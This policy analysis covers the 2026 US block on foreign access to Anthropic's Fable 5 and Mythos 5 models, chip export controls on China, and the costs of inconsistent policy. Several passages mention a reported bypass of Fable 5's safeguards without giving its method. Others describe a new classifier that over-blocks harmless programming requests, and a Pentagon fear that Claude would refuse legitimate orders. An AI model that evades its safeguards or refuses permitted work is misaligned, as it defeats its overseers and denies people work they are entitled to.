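On June 26 Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fortune (2026) puts the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. That order makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the model.

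Commerce withdrew the rest of the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on standards for this and future releases, and report malicious activity, according to Frenkel and Swanson. It also promised officials expanded access to important new models before release, along with staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued testing that Anthropic and the government had done together for nearly two years.

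Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back. In *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Spencer Fane objects that he set no criteria for doing so and gave companies no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The firm represented Legion, so it is not a neutral source, but the objection is sound. In September, Lutnick said of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked," in an interview reported in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

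The order worked as a bargaining tool, but it is less certain that the order was needed to get Anthropic to fix the bypass. Sacks says Amodei had refused to fix it, while Anthropic says it had barely heard what the problem was.

### The most it could have cost a rival

The block added at most about 0.6 months to a rival's lag by keeping it from learning from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Let *s* be the part of the rival's pace that comes from learning from these models, in frontier-months per calendar month. By the lag formula, blocking both models for *t* months adds *s* × *t* to the lag. The block lasted 18 days, or 0.59 months, and *s* is at most about 1 because, over time, a lab that only copies can't move faster than the labs it copies.

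The real figure must be much lower. If distillation is the main reason that the Chinese lag has been shrinking, as one US official believes, it adds at least 0.1 to the Chinese pace. The table shows what the block would have cost if all the learning had come from these two models, and what a year-long ban would cost on the same assumption:

| Part of the rival's pace that comes from the two models | Cost of 18 days | Cost of a year |
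|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 days | 1.2 months |
| 0.5 | 9 days | 6 months |
| 1 (the ceiling) | 18 days | 12 months |

Even the top row's estimate is probably too high for the block's effect, because Chinese labs could still learn from Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and other models. The order did stop labs that were already evading Anthropic's own ban on use from China, but only because Anthropic cut off all users. If Anthropic had been able to sort users by nationality, anyone with a convincing American account would have kept access.

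If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Fable 5's answers, as Michael Kratsios alleged, the block took away about half of the 37 days it had to do so between the two models' releases. Kimi K3 still came out, and its successor had caught up with Mythos 5 by October.

The block may also have slowed American development. Anthropic's foreign employees could not lawfully use Mythos 5 for two weeks, or Fable 5 for 18 days. If that slowed overall American progress by 10% for those two weeks, it delayed the frontier by 1.4 days, nearly as much as the rival's delay in the table's top row. A disruption at one company probably delayed the frontier by less than that, but both effects are so small that the block might not have widened the American lead at all.

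### What the ceiling leaves out

The calculation covers only how fast a rival's own models improve. It does not count the effect on any hackers who were using the American models in live operations and would have lost access overnight. Officials have not identified any such group, apart from the reported suspicion about Mythos, and a group that relied on the bypass could have switched to another model for the same work. The block also helped if the government used the 18 days to repair its own systems.

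A lasting ban would have a different effect, as the table's last column suggests, but only if it covered every American model of similar strength. A ban on two models would stop having that effect as soon as another company released a better model.

The threat of another order may last longer than the order itself. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate with the government before a release. On the day Commerce eased the block, OpenAI released its next model to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. If officials routinely held new models back for 30 days, rivals would start learning from each one a month later. Every model would be late by the same amount, so this would set a rival back only once, by up to 30 days multiplied by *s*, or up to three days if *s* is 0.1.

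### Was GLM-5.2 China's reply?

Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 so soon after the order that the release looked like a response to it. Z.ai gave paying subscribers access on June 13 and published the weights on June 16 (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*), which is why sources differ on the release date.

Z.ai wanted people to connect its launch with the block. Its announcement, quoted in GMT8 Press' *After the ban of the strongest Anthropic model* (2026), referred to moments when "some cutting-edge models suddenly become unavailable". The launch was at 17:21, the same clock time at which Anthropic had received Lutnick's letter. If Z.ai meant Beijing time, it launched 12 hours after the letter arrived.

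GLM-5.2 must have been essentially finished when the order came, because nobody trains a model with 753 billion parameters in 12 hours or in four days. The order therefore can't explain how capable the model was. At most it affected the launch date. i-SCOOP notes that Z.ai published no benchmark results at first, which was unusual for a release of this size, and June 13 was a Saturday. Z.ai may well have moved the launch forward by a few days to take advantage of the news.

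The order did help Z.ai market its model, because customers who had just lost access to one model could switch to one that Washington couldn't turn off. Z.ai's founder soon predicted open-weight models at Fable's level "sooner than Q1 2027", according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*. The prediction proved right for hacking within months, though Moonshot was the first to reach that level.

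### False alarm or sensible precaution?

James Lewis, a technology policy fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis, calls the ban "irrelevant" in a piece for the center. He argues that officials overstated the risk and showed no real evidence of it, and that several other countries are nearly as good at hacking as the United States. He adds that China recently announced two or three programmes that find software flaws about as well as Mythos, and asks what the ban was denying China if it already has the capability.

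Lewis's claim about China is his weakest, because it relies on an announcement. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 that summer, the model was far behind Mythos Preview at writing exploits. His argument about evidence is stronger. Officials cited an NSA review and Kessler cited the government's own assessments, but the public has seen neither. Lewis thinks the government should have released at least some of its intelligence, if it had any.

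The case for acting anyway is that officials had to decide before they knew how serious the bypass was. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. If a bypass could give the public that ability, attacks might begin before officials had proof of the danger. A pause can be undone, and like evacuating a building, it is not a mistake merely because the danger turns out to be small.

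Put simply, a pause is worth its cost if

*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the bypass is serious, *H* is the harm that the pause would prevent, and *C* is what the pause costs. Most of the public argument was about *p*. But *H* includes only harm that attackers couldn't do with some other model. If GPT-5.5 would serve them just as well, *H* is close to zero and the pause is pointless however serious the bypass is. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (Foreign Policy In Focus, 2026) makes this its main complaint: the government left GPT-5.5 alone.

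On June 12, officials could not be sure that other models were good enough substitutes, and Fable 5 had been public for three days. A pause of a few days while CAISI compared the models would have been easy to defend. The case for a longer block grew weaker because the harm increased each day and the most important test was quick to run.

The case for blocking Mythos 5 was never strong. The reported bypass was of Fable 5's safeguards, and Mythos 5 was already restricted to organisations that Anthropic had chosen. Officials knew from the SK Telecom case that they could have any one of those organisations removed by asking. Blocking the model for everyone took a defensive tool from the people whose job was to fix the flaws that worried the government, and the approved American organisations waited two weeks to get it back.

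## Would looser controls keep China dependent, or do tight ones push it to build its own?

Looser chip controls probably would not keep China dependent on American technology, because Beijing limits how many American chips its companies may import. Tight controls probably push China to put more effort into making its own. But there is no good evidence that Chinese chips have arrived sooner, or work better, than the American chips Washington withheld.

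### The case for selling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued for years that Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China. He says sales make Chinese companies dependent on American technology, while bans force Chinese chipmakers to innovate and give Huawei an opening (ABC News, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). Programmers who build on Nvidia's software tools can't easily switch to another company's chips, and money a Chinese lab spends at Nvidia doesn't fund Huawei's next design.

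Huang accepts some limits. He told the Senate Banking Committee in written testimony (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026) that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. Nvidia has a commercial interest in looser controls. In 2025 Huang told investors that American companies were effectively shut out of a Chinese AI market worth $50 billion.

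Some people outside Nvidia agree with Huang. Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that Washington is building the rival it fears by pushing Chinese firms towards local suppliers. Mueller also thinks that controls on compute can work only if they spread to more and more of the digital economy. The November rule on rented chips is some evidence for that.

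Alvin Graylin, a fellow at Stanford, and Jon Rosenwasser, a former US intelligence official, give the fullest version of this argument in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (2026). They argue that three years of chip controls failed to open a lasting gap, and that the gap narrowed. They suggest that denying China access may have sped this up by forcing it to build cheap, open AI systems of its own, which it then gave away. They accept that if the safeguards on a model like Mythos failed, a hostile actor could gain a real advantage against fragile financial and infrastructure systems, but they don't think denying access can prevent this.

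### Trying harder and doing better

The argument that controls backfire combines a claim about effort with a claim about results. The first is that controls make China try harder to replace American chips. To support it, we would need to see Chinese spending, purchases or research rise more after a control than they would have without it.

The claim about results is that this effort leaves China better off than if it had simply bought American chips. A new Huawei chip is not enough to show this, because without the controls Chinese labs would have had Nvidia's chips in the meantime. Let *A* be the American compute that controls keep out of China in a given year, not counting whatever gets through anyway. Let *H* be the extra compute that Chinese factories produce that year because of the controls. The controls leave China with more new compute that year only if

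*H* > *A*

Suppose, purely for illustration, that controls keep out 60 units of compute a year. Chinese factories start at 20 units a year, and their output would grow by 30% a year in an open market but grows by 50% under controls:

| Year | Chinese output, open market | Chinese output, controls | Extra output (*H*) | Net effect on China (*H* − *A*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 30 | 4 | −56 |
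| 2 | 34 | 45 | 11 | −49 |
| 3 | 44 | 68 | 24 | −36 |
| 4 | 57 | 101 | 44 | −16 |
| 5 | 74 | 152 | 78 | +18 |

In this example, the controls greatly speed up the growth of the Chinese chip industry, but China still gets less compute for four years and doesn't make up the accumulated loss until the seventh year. It would take longer if American sales to China would also have grown without the controls. So even if Huang is right about the Chinese chip industry in the 2030s, he could be wrong about Chinese hacking models in 2027.

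In Rhodium Group's scenarios, the American advantage in 2030 is fivefold under both a loose policy with slow Chinese chip production and a strict policy with fast production. By this rough comparison, even if strict controls were the only reason Chinese production grew fast, the United States would be no worse off in 2030 and would have had a bigger advantage in 2027. It might be worse off after 2030 if Chinese factories kept growing faster.

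Chinese chipmakers may also be held back more by a lack of advanced manufacturing machines, which fall under separate controls, than by a lack of effort. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that those controls were crucial to keeping the American lead, ABC News reports. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from a Washington think tank that favours tight controls, calls for Japan and the Netherlands to help keep the best machines out of China. Without those machines, extra money and determination would produce fewer extra chips, so Huang's argument is stronger if China can get them.

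### What Beijing did with the H200

Washington tested the argument that looser controls keep China dependent when it allowed sales of Nvidia's H200. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved sales of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, including 150,000 to Tencent and 75,000 to Alibaba, according to House committee figures reported in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

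Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H200 chips, but in July it told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy a limited number. Each company had to say how many chips it wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" and that analysts thought it was still focused on self-sufficiency.

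The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, but each company had to keep most of its American-licensed allowance outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, even though Chinese technology companies wanted the chips (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*).

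The chips in Hong Kong that Beijing refused could have supported about 40 training runs at once, each using 10^26 operations and lasting 100 days. For much of 2026, Beijing was therefore doing more than Washington to keep H200s out of Chinese data centres. Later in November, Nvidia announced that it was "no longer shipping" the H200 and some other chips to China, even though it had American approval.

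Beijing also attached a condition that seems designed to prevent dependence. Companies could use H200s only to train models and had to run the finished models on Chinese chips, according to 권 (2026), in *中, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진*. Running models for customers creates steady demand for chips, which the condition reserves for Chinese chipmakers. Chinese labs would get American chips for training, where they were shortest of compute, while Huawei would keep its customers and the revenue to improve its products.

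American controls probably made Beijing more determined to become technologically self-reliant, but it had that goal before they began. Huang's supporters could reasonably argue that American policy made Beijing behave this way, because Washington kept tightening its chip rules and eventually required licences even for the H20, which Nvidia had made for China, so no sensible government would rely on American supply. However, China set up its first national chip fund in 2014, and Jin and colleagues list technological self-reliance among the priorities of its 2016 five-year plan. The third chip fund, worth $47 billion, followed in May 2024.

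The origin of China's push for self-reliance makes little difference to the choice Washington faces now. If Beijing always wanted self-reliance, sales could not have made China much more dependent. If American controls created Beijing's distrust, a few months of looser licensing evidently did not remove it.

If Beijing changed its mind and let all the chips in, Chinese labs would have more compute, and their hacking models would probably improve faster. In return, Washington could threaten to cut off the supply. Rhodium Group describes this as a bet that China's dependence will turn into strategic leverage. For hacking, it looks like a poor bet, because a cut-off would slow the next model but leave the lab with every model it had already trained. The threat also gives Beijing a reason to keep investing in its own chips, which reduces the dependence that makes the threat work.

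The dependence is mutual. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, so Beijing could respond to a cut-off by withholding them.

### Did three years of controls backfire?

The gap narrowed, at least in AISI's hacking tests, and Graylin and Rosenwasser infer from this that the controls failed and may have backfired. But the gap could have narrowed faster without the controls, and Chinese labs never had to do without American chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. That would be about 750,000 chips, at roughly 2 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other equipment.

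The estimate is uncertain because part of it rests on trade statistics that don't separate AI servers from ordinary ones, and SemiAnalysis, the firm that produced it, sells the underlying data. But if it is even half right, Chinese labs did much of their catching up on Nvidia hardware, so their progress is weak evidence of how well Chinese chips can replace it. In that case, supporters of the controls also can't claim that a policy with so many leaks kept China nearly as short of chips as they wanted.

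The cheap, open alternative that Graylin and Rosenwasser describe also consists mainly of models. A customer in Brazil can use a good open model instead of an American one, but a Chinese lab still needs chips to train its next model. More efficient training probably makes up for only some of the missing chips.

Their own example of the H200 fits poorly with the idea that denial drives China to self-reliance. They write that Beijing steered labs away from the H200, a better chip, to create demand for Chinese ones, and they treat this as evidence that China is not racing towards advanced AI at any cost. But Beijing did this just after Washington had made the H200 easier to buy.

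The claim about effort has better support. Jin and colleagues cite earlier research in which American restrictions appear to have spurred Chinese companies to find domestic substitutes. Chinese experts predict that this will continue in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026). Global Times is a state newspaper, and Beijing would like Washington to believe that controls are futile, so the prediction is weak evidence by itself. Still, companies that keep losing access to a supplier are likely to look for another.

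### A study of open-source AI

Jin and colleagues tried to measure part of this response. They counted how often people copied projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, in the weeks around four American policy events. These were the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which mostly subsidized American chipmaking, and the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They hypothesized that Chinese developers would turn to open AI software when access to foreign technology became less certain.

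After the events, developers in the Chinese group made 0.143 more copies a week of the average project related to language models, or about one extra copy every seven weeks. The increase in the American group was 0.012 copies a week. The researchers also compared these projects with unrelated software, which helps to rule out a general rise in Chinese activity on GitHub as the cause.

The study's main weakness is that it identifies Chinese users by time of day, counting activity before 6 p.m. as Chinese and anything later as American. GitHub records activity in Universal Time. If the study used that clock, its Chinese group includes the whole European working day and the morning in New York. The Chinese group also covers 18 hours and the American group only six. If people copied projects at a constant rate and everyone reacted equally to the events studied, the Chinese increase would still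 be three times the American one. The study found a ratio of about twelve, so the longer window can't explain all of it, but the true difference between the countries could be much smaller than it looks.

Other news might also explain the increase. DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 rule, and a popular new model gives people a reason to copy AI projects regardless of export controls. The comparison with unrelated software doesn't rule this out, because the news was about AI.

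The study's finding on efficiency research has a similar limitation. The study measures the difference between the number of Chinese and American papers on each subject, not the share of each country's papers on that subject. If Chinese researchers published more AI papers of every kind, the measure would rise even if their interests had not changed.

Jin and colleagues claim only that the controls are associated with more open AI activity in China, and their evidence can't support more than that. A stronger test would use developers' stated locations and compare those whose employers lost access to chips with those whose employers did not. The study also does not measure hacking ability, so at best it supports the claim about effort.

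### Encryption and spyware

The United States had a similar argument about encryption in the 1990s. It treated strong encryption software as a munition, and companies could generally export only products with short, 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. American customers could buy products with 128-bit keys, which have 2^88 times as many possible values.

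Software companies warned that US export limits on strong encryption would lead foreign customers to buy it from someone else, much as Huang warns about chips. They were largely right, because the mathematics was public and a small team abroad could write a product as good as the American one. The US government lifted most of the limits in 2000.

Spyware controls ran into a different problem, because companies could move to avoid them. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which dozens of countries coordinate their export controls, added intrusion software to their list. But some countries never joined the arrangement and others enforced it loosely. The Atlantic Council mapped the industry and found that spyware companies moved as a result. The Israeli company QuaDream, for example, used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers after Israeli export controls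 restricted it.

When BIS proposed an American version of the Wassenaar rules in 2015, security researchers objected that they might need a licence to tell a foreign colleague about a software flaw. BIS never put that version into force, and in 2017 Wassenaar's members agreed on exemptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks.

These cases are a poor guide to chips, because a rival needs very different things to replace each product:

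| Controlled product | What a rival needs to replace it | Quality of the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption software | Published mathematics and a few programmers | As good as the original |
| Spyware | Skilled staff and a seller in a laxer country | Often the same product |
| Advanced AI chips | Factories, rare machines and years of practice | Huawei's best chips far behind Nvidia's |
| Hosted AI models | Many chips and a strong lab | Four to seven months behind at hacking in mid-2026 |

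Anyone can copy an encryption program for almost nothing, but chips have to be manufactured, and very few factories can make the best ones. A spyware company can reopen in another country within months, but Nvidia can't, and no company in a country with looser controls sells chips as good. The experience with spyware is more relevant to data centres and subsidiaries because they can move, which may be why the November rule on rented chips applies worldwide.

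A hosted model falls in between. Its developer can withdraw it, which nobody could do with an encryption program that had already left the country. But rivals have been matching American models within months, so a ban on access would quickly lose most of its value unless it also covered each new model. Published weights are the closest match to encryption software because nobody can recall them. The security researchers' objection applies to every AI model that is good at hacking.

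### China drafts its own controls

China is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, but in October 2026 it proposed export controls with a similar purpose. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. China's commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Public consultation closed on November 15, and the ministry is working on the final rules. Exporters have already had to register certain transfers since October 16.

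The Chinese draft applies when a company deploys a model containing restricted technology abroad. It does not apply when foreigners use a Chinese model through a website, app or API. This is almost the reverse of Washington's June letter to Anthropic, which treated a foreigner's use of a hosted model as an export. The Chinese approach lets DeepSeek and Alibaba keep selling to foreign customers while Beijing monitors what leaves the country.

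How it would treat open-weight models is less clear. The ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source exports and exempted technology that is already public. A lab might therefore need permission to publish a powerful new model, but Beijing would not try to control copies of old ones. FDD reports that officials had considered going further in July, when they discussed controls on both open and closed models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, with light licensing for weaker models and much closer monitoring of stronger ones. They also discussed tougher criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models, which suggests that Beijing now thinks its labs' models are worth copying.

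If Beijing holds back its best open models, that would be evidence against the idea that American pressure makes Chinese AI more open. Washington tightened its chip rules in November, just as Beijing was considering whether to publish less. Chinese openness seems to depend at least partly on how dangerous and valuable Beijing thinks its models are.

Fewer open releases would also make Chinese progress harder to measure. AISI and CAISI can run a downloaded model on their own machines as often as they like. They could still test a hosted model through its developer's service, but the developer can limit their use or refuse them access. When the two institutes tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public, they managed only a few tests. Some models may not be available abroad at all. AsiaOne reports that the July talks also covered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, including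 unreleased ones.

This could badly distort the measured lag. If Chinese labs stayed 5.5 months behind the American frontier but started keeping each new model private for four months, foreign testers would measure a lag of 9.5 months even though the labs had not slowed down. If this happened in 2027, the longer lag would look just like the effect supporters of the rule on rented chips expect. Testers could correct for the delay if they knew when each lab had finished training its model, but a government that restricts exports of its best models has little reason to let labs publish those dates.

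## What does inconsistent policy cost in competitiveness and security?

Inconsistent American policy took useful tools away from allied defenders in June 2026 and gave foreign customers a good reason to keep a substitute ready. Whether it pushed many customers to Chinese models is much less certain, because most of the measured shift came before June and low prices could explain a large part of it.

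Policy can be inconsistent in three ways. Two controls can work against each other, the government can suddenly reverse a decision, or it can restrict one product but not a similar one. All three happened in the first half of 2026.

### Selling chips while blocking models

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 900,000 American AI chips to Chinese companies. On June 12 the department cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, partly because Chinese military intelligence might use them. The block kept Chinese hackers away from these two American models, but the chips could help Chinese labs build hacking models of their own.

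If the worry was Chinese hacking, selling the chips mattered more than blocking the newest models, because the chips keep working for years and the block set Chinese labs back a few days at most. A defender of both decisions could respond that Washington was selling an older chip while protecting the newest models.

The government also worked against its own plans for defence. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump's executive order of June 2, gave officials 30 days to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. Ten days later, the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to switch off its two strongest models for everyone.

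### From a voluntary review to a licence in ten days

The White House reversed course before issuing the executive order. It had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May, after inviting top AI executives, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | The White House postpones an order on reviewing new models |
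| June 2 | Trump signs a nearly identical order, with voluntary review |
| June 12 | Commerce requires a licence for foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 26 | Commerce lets approved American organisations use Mythos 5; OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
| June 30 | Commerce withdraws its controls on both Anthropic models |
| July 9 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public with the government's approval |

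Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer may also work with officials to choose those partners. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) refers to reports that lobbying cut the period from 90 days.

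The order gave officials 60 days to design this process, but no agreed process existed when the dispute over Fable 5 began on day ten.

The order also provides that its section on model releases does not authorise mandatory licensing. Commerce still required a licence under export law, which it could do because another clause preserves agencies' existing powers. But a company that read the order on June 2 would have had little reason to expect to need a licence on June 12.

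### Did the government treat similar models alike?

Anthropic complained that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on the market even though it could do what had alarmed officials about Fable 5. Fable 5 found flaws when someone exploited a gap in its safeguards, whereas GPT-5.5, by Anthropic's account, found the same flaws without anyone having to bypass a safeguard.

According to Amazon's report, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight succeeded.

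Officials could answer that a failure in a model's safeguards matters more when the model is more capable. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. That was a reason to examine Fable 5 more closely than GPT-5.5, at least for a few days.

It doesn't explain the treatment of Mythos 5. While that model was offline, OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for security work, more capable and more permissive. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

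The government treated OpenAI's next model more like Anthropic's, though by a different method. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners (Quartz, 2026). *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that customers needed government clearance, which in practice meant that OpenAI shared names and officials gave feedback. Quartz notes that a government-curated list went beyond the voluntary review in Trump's order.

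CAISI tested OpenAI's model, OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, and the public got access after 13 days. OpenAI described its limits as voluntary, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process a "collaborative back and forth". Anthropic, by contrast, faced penalties if it disobeyed, and its public customers lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days after many had started using it.

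Part of the difference may come from how the companies behaved. Officials say they asked Anthropic to act voluntarily before sending the letter; Anthropic disputes this. Rewarding cooperation can be reasonable, but if market access depends on how a company responds to an informal request, other companies can't tell in advance which models the government will restrict.

### The Pentagon's separate dispute

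Anthropic was already in a dispute with another part of the government. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, a label that Chatham House says no American company had received before. Dario Amodei had refused to give way over concerns that the military could use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones.

Courts have split over whether the US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August a judge in California found that one version of the label was "unlawful retaliation" and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel label, issued under a different rule. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic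 would alter Claude to refuse national security work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The September ruling allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems.

Axios noted in June that one part of the government considered Anthropic's technology too dangerous for its own use while another considered it too dangerous for foreigners. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because the Pentagon feared that Claude would refuse legitimate orders and Commerce feared that Anthropic's models would help the wrong people.

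Chatham House cites reports that Anthropic engineers were helping the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, use Mythos in operations against foreign adversaries. Those reports are harder to reconcile with the Pentagon's position.

### Why customers keep a substitute

A company that depends on a model can lose money whenever the model becomes unavailable. Suppose it loses $50,000 a day without the model, so an 18-day block costs it $900,000, and that keeping a second model ready costs $45,000 a year. The backup is worth paying for if the company expects such a block more than once in 20 years.

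Before June, most customers probably thought the risk was lower than that, but after June a sensible customer would put it higher. If a better open model cuts the annual cost of a back-up to $9,000, the back-up is also worth having for a company that expects a block only once in 100 years. Customers can therefore start to hedge because Washington frightened them, because open models improved, or for both reasons.

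A company with a backup model may still send nearly all its work to the American one, so the immediate loss of sales can be small. The larger risk for American developers comes later, because a customer that has already tested a substitute and connected it to its systems can easily leave over price.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, reported in early July that customers, especially in Europe, now wanted fallback options and that many more American companies were talking about open models. The best open models were Chinese. A Western company could run one on its own machines, but doing so would risk its reputation, and Washington might later forbid it.

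After Moonshot released Kimi K3, American officials discussed restricting access to Chinese models and even considered applying export controls to what American companies buy from abroad, according to Just Security. If Washington did this, customers that had adopted a Chinese model to protect themselves from changes in American policy could lose access to it because of another such change. Woodward and Rogoyski, researchers at the University of Surrey, therefore advise governments to keep lawful copies of open models and the machines to run them.

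Woodward and Rogoyski compare the problem to satellite navigation and conclude that "coercion invites exit", even among allies. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China each responded by paying for its own navigation system, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

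Giving up American technology is harder with AI than with navigation systems. A navigation system can serve for decades, but a frontier model falls behind within months. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion before anyone trains a model on it. They also cite an index of national AI projects in which about 70% have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. Many governments that want independence from the United States are therefore relying partly on American partners to achieve it.

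Most governments can afford a more modest option. They could run open or licensed models on machines they control, which would cost tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. This would keep important services going if the US blocked access to its models, but the replacements would be weaker and probably Chinese.

### What allied defenders lost

The European Union suffered the clearest loss. Chatham House reports that Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost that access within days. When Commerce first restored access for trusted partners, on June 26, all of them were American.

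Allies waited longer than the 18 days the controls lasted. Anthropic said on June 30 that it was still working with the government to extend access to international partners. On July 9, 27 days after the block began, Mythos 5 was still available only to a narrow set of American organisations, according to Quartz.

Woodward and Rogoyski explain that companies using the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud services lost access at the same time, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic. Some had built the models into their daily work and had to stop in the middle of tasks. Their contracts usually gave them no remedy.

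The harm to security depends on whose software needed checking. If an American company uses Mythos to find and repair a flaw in a popular browser, European users get the repair too. Project Glasswing had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software by the time of the block, according to Foreign Policy In Focus. But American partners have little reason to search a European tax system or a regional power company's network. Only defenders with access to those systems can search them, and the block took Mythos away from those defenders.

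The harm was probably modest, because allied defenders could still use GPT-5.5 and other models, and no one has publicly linked a successful attack to the gap in access. It would be worse if the blocked model were far ahead of every substitute, because allied defenders would lose their best model while attackers could keep using open ones.

The US could also lose independent testing. Chatham House warns that limits on foreign access can shut out other countries' AI safety institutes. Britain's AISI produced much of the evidence on how far Chinese models trail American ones, so shutting it out would leave the US government knowing less about whether its controls work.

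### Releases that companies cannot schedule

A developer can plan for a fixed 30-day review by finishing the model a month earlier, telling customers when to expect it and having computing power ready for that date. An open-ended request is harder to plan for. Expensive chips may sit idle, or the company may have to give them other work and then delay the launch again.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to its first partners, it could say only that it hoped for a wider release in the coming weeks. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that government approval of customers should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from defenders and foreign partners. OpenAI has an obvious interest in selling to more people, but Anthropic's customers had the same complaint about defenders.

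Roytburg and Nolan quote Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, as saying that the country now had an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Critics worry that officials could use such a system to favour some companies, since it has no published criteria or appeals process.

Customers also have to plan for changes in policy. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. An American company with engineers from 20 countries might build a system for these checks and never use it, or might suddenly need one. Reddie (2026) argues in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that neither companies nor the government clearly understand who is responsible for what when foreigners use a model hosted in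 the United States.

Inconsistent policy may also weaken security in a less visible way. If a report like the one from Amazon's researchers can take a product off the market, companies have a reason to search less thoroughly or share less of what they find. No one has shown that this has happened, and Anthropic has since invited outside researchers to report new flaws. A clear rule about which flaws justify a shutdown would make reporting them less risky.

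### Stocking up while sales are allowed

A rival that expects export controls to tighten can buy chips early. Suppose a Chinese lab wants 50,000 chips a year, and Washington allows sales one year and forbids them the next. If the lab buys 100,000 in the first year, it ends the second year with as many chips as it would have had under free trade, and it gets half of them early. Washington would have disrupted Nvidia's sales without reducing the lab's computing power.

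In practice, a lab may not have the money to buy two years' supply of chips, and chips bought early are less advanced than those it could have bought later. Beijing also hindered stockpiling in 2026 by leaving H200s stuck in Hong Kong. But a period of loose controls can still add to China's supply after it ends. If Washington stopped licensing new sales, those H200s would still be in Hong Kong, and Beijing could let them into the mainland.

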